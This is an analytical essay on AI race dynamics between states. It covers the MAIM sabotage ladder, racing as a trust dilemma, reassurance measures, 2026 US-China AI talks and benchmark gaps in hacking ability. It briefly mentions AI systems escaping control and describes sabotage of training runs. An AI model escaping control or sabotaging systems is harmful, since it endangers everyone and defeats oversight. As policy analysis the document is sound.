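Superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually bad. States normally lose trade and allies if they break treaties, which gives others some reason to trust them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, points out that nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. The essay gives a more than 50 percent chance that the only country with superintelligence would get such an advantage. A war could start even if the chance is lower, as many people would say, because the follower acts on its own estimate.

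### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In the 50-to-80 percent example, the declining side would prefer to wait only if a war would do it more than 400 units of damage. A nuclear war would probably do far more damage than it could prevent, so a follower has good reason to look for a less destructive option.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a rival will choose sabotage. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate that second-strike capability creates.

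The argument is that a rival's superintelligence endangers a state whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control can dictate terms, and a system that escapes control threatens everyone. States will therefore disable any project that might produce a superintelligence, and a government that knows this will not start one.

The saboteurs have plenty of options, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange on a ladder:

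- spying on the developers' messages, phones and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to tamper with the training data, or hacking the training run so that the finished model disappoints
- open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or nearby power plants
- missiles or bombs aimed at the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

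Protecting a project against all this would be very hard. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction, and burying it would not protect it from hackers or disloyal staff.

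The warning sign that most worries Hendrycks and colleagues is an "intelligence recursion", their name for fast recursive self-improvement. But rivals act on their own judgement of the risk, so a state can expect sabotage if any of them believes that its project "poses an unacceptable risk".

If sabotage works, it stops any lead from becoming decisive. A country with a 12-month lead loses all of it if two acts of sabotage each set it back six months. If its rival then pulls ahead, the country can sabotage the rival's data centres in turn.

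The saboteur, however, has to act well before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive and the leader progresses twice as fast as the follower, so its lead grows by a month every month. If the follower needs four months to find out how far the leader has got and three to carry out the sabotage, it has to start when the lead is five months. If the leader progresses three times as fast, the lead grows by 14 months in that time, so the follower would have to start while the faster project was still two months behind its own. These numbers are invented, but they show how a quick takeoff could make states attack projects that aren't ahead.

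### Would sabotage keep the peace?

MAIM depends on states knowing what their rivals are doing. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy. They think one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most of these companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. The inspector could be an AI system that examines the code on site and reports only whether the facility is building a forbidden kind of model, so that no secrets get out. They admit this is speculative.

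If spying is as easy as "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests, though, the follower can steal the leader's model instead of sabotaging it. MAIM seems to matter most when spies can learn what a project is doing but can't steal the model.

Better information could prevent an attack or provoke one. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of beating Russia if Japan attacked immediately, while the Russians were almost certain they would win. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct the Russians, because they wouldn't have believed an announcement, and a full explanation would have given away Japan's plan. More openness might have prevented that war. But a follower that learns the leader's new model is better than it feared has a stronger reason to attack.

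I think the vagueness of the trigger is a more serious weakness. A government can't stay below a threshold its rivals haven't stated, and different rivals may set it in different places. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the escalation ladder in advance and to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers. But the ladder only ranks the responses, without specifying what progress would justify each one.

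Covert sabotage also makes a poor threat. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives hackers cover. But an engineer who blames a bug has no reason to expect sabotage of the next attempt, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. A government might also make the opposite and worse mistake of blaming a rival for a real bug and retaliating.

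Attacking a rival's AI project could lead to escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should build up their ability to hack AI projects, so that they never need missiles, and put large data centres far from cities in case they do. Both steps would reduce the number of deaths, but neither guarantees that a nuclear power won't retaliate after its most important project is destroyed.

States sometimes consider this kind of attack and decide against it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff they describe to last for decades, but they hope it will give governments time to agree on ways of checking each other's projects.

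### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that two assumptions supporters use to justify a race to superintelligence are strong reasons against it. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear power, then Russia and China should see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, and may attack the project. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but the argument for racing assumes they do understand. The project could be secret, but it would need too many chips and too much electricity to hide. Or the rivals could believe they might win the race,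 but then the race is close and the United States may lose it.

A racing state also has to keep control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A rapid jump is also when developers are most likely to lose control, and a race leaves them less time to prepare. A system that could subdue foreign armies would also give enormous power at home to whoever commands it, so the United States could win the race and stop being a democracy.

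A state has to get past all three of these dangers, one after another. If it had a 70 percent chance of getting past each one, it would have only a 34 percent chance of getting past them all.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" instead of a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that nobody races, and it races only because it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a state, a race between the two is worth 1, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 4, the state should always race. If the dangers of racing reduce that value to 2, it should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

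Inspections can therefore prevent a race only in the second case. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could detect a superintelligence project because it would look quite different from civilian AI. I doubt this, because the companies that sell AI services currently also seem most likely to build the most powerful systems, and the same data centres could serve both purposes.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who are sure superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who thinks a lead would bring modest military and economic benefits has less reason to fear an attack, and can consistently favour staying ahead. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage need not involve a race to superintelligence.

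### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that it would not destroy them even if it could. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. The United States would have to rule out what the paper calls "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage against another country's survival.

A government's promise not to dominate its rivals is hard to trust for two reasons. The gains from domination could far exceed any penalty the government can set today for breaking its word later. And even if the government is sincere now, its successors may not be, or it may change its mind once it has the power to dominate.

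Spending money to show good faith does not help much. A government that secretly plans to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than an honest one, so it will willingly spend just as much. Public promises are slightly better, because breaking them hurts a country's reputation. But voters may not mind if their government cheats a foreign enemy, and a country that dominates the world has little need for a good reputation.

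Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits. The United States could place assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it dominated other countries and otherwise get back. The deposit would have to be worth more to it than domination, and a deposit that valuable is hard to imagine. A country strong enough to dominate everyone might also be able to take its deposit back by force.

The most convincing step would be to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest list several obstacles:

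- Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to be sure that no secret system exists without the restriction, perhaps by tracking much of the computing power in the United States.
- An AI system that refuses to design weapons may still make discoveries that help people to design them.
- The restriction would have to survive in every later system that the first one helps to build.

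They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI system to behave. This would be easy to do but also easy to reverse. Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove, but the technology may be several years away.

Patell and Guest accept that a rival probably can't be completely reassured if it is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But a real rival would be unsure. It might give a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then trample others. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 12.5 percent. If diplomacy and the other measures halve the last figure, the danger falls to about 6 percent, and a rival that would start a war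 over a 10 percent danger would stay at peace.

Fearon's model suggests that the leader could also give away some of its growing power. Sharing computing power or its best models would reduce the change that its rival fears, but the leader would give up part of its lead, which few governments would do willingly.

### What people do in simulated races

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising offers a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Teams play governments and technology companies that develop increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years. Races tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity also played a critical part.

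This fits the theory fairly well but supports it only weakly. The study collects the facilitators' impressions and has no comparison group. The designers also decided which technologies exist and what they do, so the players were reacting to the designers' theory of AI. Players also don't risk a real war when they order an attack on a data centre.

### Official talks between the United States and China

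The United States and China, the two governments most likely to find themselves in this position, agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in September, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News).

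Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, and both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

Much was still undecided. In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the two sides to discuss at the next session what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report, and how quickly. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

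Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

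An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system, or a failed training run, for an act of war. It does much less to solve the commitment problem, since neither government has announced any limit on how capable its systems may become. The US still restricts China's access to advanced chips, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two sides set their next session for 27 November 2026.

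## How large the gaps between AI systems are now

In June 2026 the two highest-scoring AI models on Epoch AI's capabilities index were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.3 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with 161.0. GPT-5 has 150 points on the same index. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158 to 170, so the 0.3-point gap is too small to show which model was ahead.

### The leader and everyone else

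Most other developers were further behind. The table lists the highest-scoring models of eight developers. It uses the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the task time horizon.

| Developer | Model | Score | GPT-5.5 Pro's time horizon compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 1.04 times |
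| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2.4 times |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 2.5 times |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 3.1 times |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 3.3 times |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 3.9 times |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 5 times |

GPT-5.5 Pro's horizon was about 2.1 times the average of the eight systems. By the r/N calculation, a leader among eight systems outweighs the other seven combined only if it has more than 4 times the average. GPT-5.5 Pro would have reached that level if it had scored about 7.6 points more and the other seven scores had stayed the same. The top score rose by 11.3 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, a 7.6-point gain takes nearly six months.

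This calculation adds time horizons together, which is not really valid. On a task where a group does no better than its best member, GPT-5.5 Pro was already 4 percent ahead of the other seven together.

The leading model also changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for much longer, for 352 days from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

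Measuring leads by model rather than by company makes the companies' leads look shorter than they were. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1, also from OpenAI, overtook it, and OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row. GPT-5 led for 61 days until GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, scored half a point more. Some models also took first place by margins too small to be statistically significant, and ignoring those changes would make several leads moderately longer.

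A long head start gives a developer little power if its system cannot do much with it. For example, OpenAI had the best model, GPT-4, for almost a year and gained no control over anybody. A few days' head start can be decisive in the lag-attack-defence model, but that model applies to a leader that is able to attack.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, while most leading Chinese developers publish theirs. The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the same as the gap between American and Chinese ones.

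Epoch AI measured the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading models for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it compared the best open-weight model with the most recent leading model that was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 16 points a year, 8 points of progress take six months, which fits the stricter definition better.

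The true gap is probably larger. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best ones.

Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

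Estimates for a single model can differ much more than this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months. CAISI had chosen its nine tests, two of which were not public, before seeing any results. Epoch AI's index supports the longer lag, because it places DeepSeek V4 Pro within half a point of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

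Estimates also differ because they measure the gap on different days. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each model with the frontier on the day that model was released. By that method, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because its score of 51 matched that of GPT-5.4. But Claude Fable 5, which was already out, scored 60 on the same index.

A follower's lag also grows every day until its next release. If a company releases a model every six months, and each model is four months behind on the day it comes out, the company's lag reaches ten months just before the next release and averages seven. Someone who measures the lag only on release days would report four months.

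Percentage differences in test scores are a worse measure of the gap than months of lag, because a small difference is compatible with almost any lag if the tests are easy enough. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also about 3 percent behind GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, where it solved 96 percent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent. But on a test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

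### What has changed since the summer

In the newest figures, the gap appears to be at the upper end of this range and may be growing. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October, they were six to seven months behind in hacking.

By late November, the gap between American and Chinese models may have been growing toward nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware, gives two reasons. The United States has tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting computing power in other Asian countries, and American developers have made distillation (training one model on another's output) harder. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable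 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that 18-point difference is due to a recent change in how the index works, so it is not comparable with the nine-point difference between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June.

Much of China's progress in AI seems to depend on following American laboratories closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow them. Ways of following them include distillation, reading what they publish, buying the same training material more cheaply and stealing secrets. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the true gap might stay the same or even widen.

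There is no agreement on how large a lead over China the United States would need to feel safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead is always better. Qian thinks the worry is partly psychological, since evaluations over the past year consistently showed China behind, yet people kept describing it as catching up or possibly winning.

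### From months to ratios

The formula 2^(L/T) converts each lag L into a ratio of time horizons, where T is the time horizons take to double. If the top score rises by 16 points a year and horizons double with every five points, the doubling time is 3.8 months. Ho and colleagues' formula gives 4.1 months for the rate of progress they measured. Both figures depend on the same rough estimates of time horizons, and progress may speed up or slow down, so the table also shows ratios for doubling times of three and six months.

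| Lag | Horizons double every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time in first place) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months (open-weight models in early 2026) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 months (average Chinese lag since 2023) | 5 times | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 14 months (largest Chinese lag since 2023) | 25 times | 11 times | 5 times |

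An error of a month or two in the doubling time matters little when the lag is short but a lot when it is long.

It is not known whether any of these ratios would be enough to win a conflict. In Tullock's contest function, a 3.4-fold advantage gives the leader a 58 percent chance of winning if decisiveness is 0.25, 77 percent if it is 1 and 99 percent if it is 4. The seven-month gap could therefore mean anything from a slight advantage to a nearly certain victory, even if time horizon is the right measure of strength, which it may well not be.

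### How one test can mislead

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the result jolted Silicon Valley.

A week later, the British and American government testers published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the best American models used 20 of the flaws to make the target run any code they chose, the most serious result such a flaw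 allows, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them.

Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at breaking into networks. Only the second skill would help disable a rival, so a ranking based on web pages is a poor guide to the balance of power.

Even within hacking, the size of the gap depends on what is measured. The best models got 1.7 times as far into the simulated network as Kimi K3, but they completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for Kimi K3. In the Chrome test, the ratio is infinite because Kimi K3 failed on all 41 flaws, though a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time could also do that by chance.

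Easy tests also hide gaps, because a test can't show which model is ahead once every model solves nearly all the problems. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 98 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95, a difference within the margin of error. But in the program-rewriting test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.

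### How fast followers catch up in hacking

Hacking is the field where current gaps matter most for a balance of power, and one of the best measured. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

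The shrinking gap offers the followers limited reassurance because the closed models they matched were released before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, which is about as long as China's average lag, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

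Such jumps have continued. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 34. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that being one level ahead would rarely be decisive. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, but still failed more than 60 percent of the full set.

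A lagging model can still be dangerous. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, which is six to seven months behind in hacking, turned such corrections into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Someone only had to direct a freely available model at the published code. This ability may be enough for a follower to deter a leader it could never defeat, because deterrence only requires being able to hurt the leader.

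A follower can also try more often. If Kimi K3 completes the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, about eleven attempts would give it the same chance of at least one success as the best American model has in a single attempt. The extra attempts could be cheap. AISI estimates that a long run on a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might lead the owner to fix the vulnerability. Extra attempts also don't help with tasks the weaker model cannot do at all.

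### Computing power and money

Gaps in resources are much wider than gaps in capability. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

With 16 times China's computing power, the United States has 94 percent of the two countries' combined total, but no single American company has all of that. If five companies held equal parts of the American share, each would have about three times as much as the whole of China but only 19 percent of the total. The Chinese companies together would be the smallest of six blocs, and no bloc would have more than the other five combined. If the US government took charge of all five American companies, it would control 94 percent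 of the total.

More training computation doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch AI has estimated how much computation was used to train each model, though some of the estimates are very speculative. By its estimates, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took over seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 3 points more. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the training computation, though its developers had eight more months of other people's discoveries to draw on.

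A 16-fold gap in computing power produces a lead of only half a year, partly because followers copy the leader. Another reason, as ChinaTalk points out, is that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a large surplus yields only a few steps.

Both of these could change. If AI systems come to do most of the research, computing power will also determine how many AI researchers a country can run. With equally good models and equally efficient software, the United States could run 16 times as many as China. If American models are also better, the two advantages multiply on tasks where the researchers' contributions add together. The gap in computing power may therefore be a better guide to a future balance of power than the six-month gap between today's models.

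### Tests are not contests

Nearly all of these figures come from giving different systems the same tasks. CAISI's scores work like Elo ratings, with tasks in place of opponents. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would win 14 of every 15 conflicts between them, because the tests didn't set the two systems against each other, for example by having one defend a network from the other.

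Having two unequal systems bargain with each other would be closer to a real contest. Suppose one AI agent is selling a machine for someone who would accept $80, and another is buying it for someone who would pay $120. Any price in between leaves both people better off and divides $40 of gains between them. A stronger buying agent might get the machine for $90, which would give the buyer $30 of those gains.

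The weaker agent still gains $10, and it can always refuse to trade. The trade can leave it worse off only if the stronger agent deceives it into accepting a price below $80. If two companies start with $1,000 each and make one such trade a year, the stronger has $1,300 after ten years and the weaker has $1,100.

An actor that ends a balance of power leaves the other side unable to refuse its demands. Skill at bargaining might help it do this, for instance by persuading a rival not to join a coalition or tricking it into giving up something it needs for its defence. But a system could win every negotiation for years and still be unable to force anyone to do anything.

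### Hidden models and the average system

The size of the leader's advantage over the average AI system in use is unknown. Epoch AI covers 168 models released since the start of 2023 and counts each once, regardless of how many people use it.

Weighting the models by use could give a very different result, because companies also sell small, cheap versions of their best models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano scores 11.4 points less than GPT-5.4 Pro, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. If nine-tenths of all use were at GPT-5.4 Nano's level and a tenth at GPT-5.4 Pro's, GPT-5.4 Pro would have about 3.5 times the average time horizon. That ratio would be a poor measure of the balance of power, since a company's small models are not its rivals.

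Unreleased models are a more serious omission. The same table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased" and gives no score for it. Mythos Preview gives an idea of how far ahead such a model can be. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 without releasing it to the general public. CAISI gave it 57 percent on the Chrome test, where models earn partial credit for each stage of an attack. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public the following month, got 38 percent.

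The public versions of released models can also be weaker than the versions their developers have. To test Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that make American models refuse to help with hacking. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, but the developer can, and a government might order it to. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, so the gap in hacking ability is smaller between the versions the public can use than between the versions the developers can use.

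Suppose a follower's best model is four months behind the best public one, and the leader has been using a better model internally for six months before releasing it. The true lag is then ten months. If horizons double every four months, a lead that looks twofold from the outside is 5.7-fold. The follower may also have an unreleased model, in which case the leader overestimates its lead.
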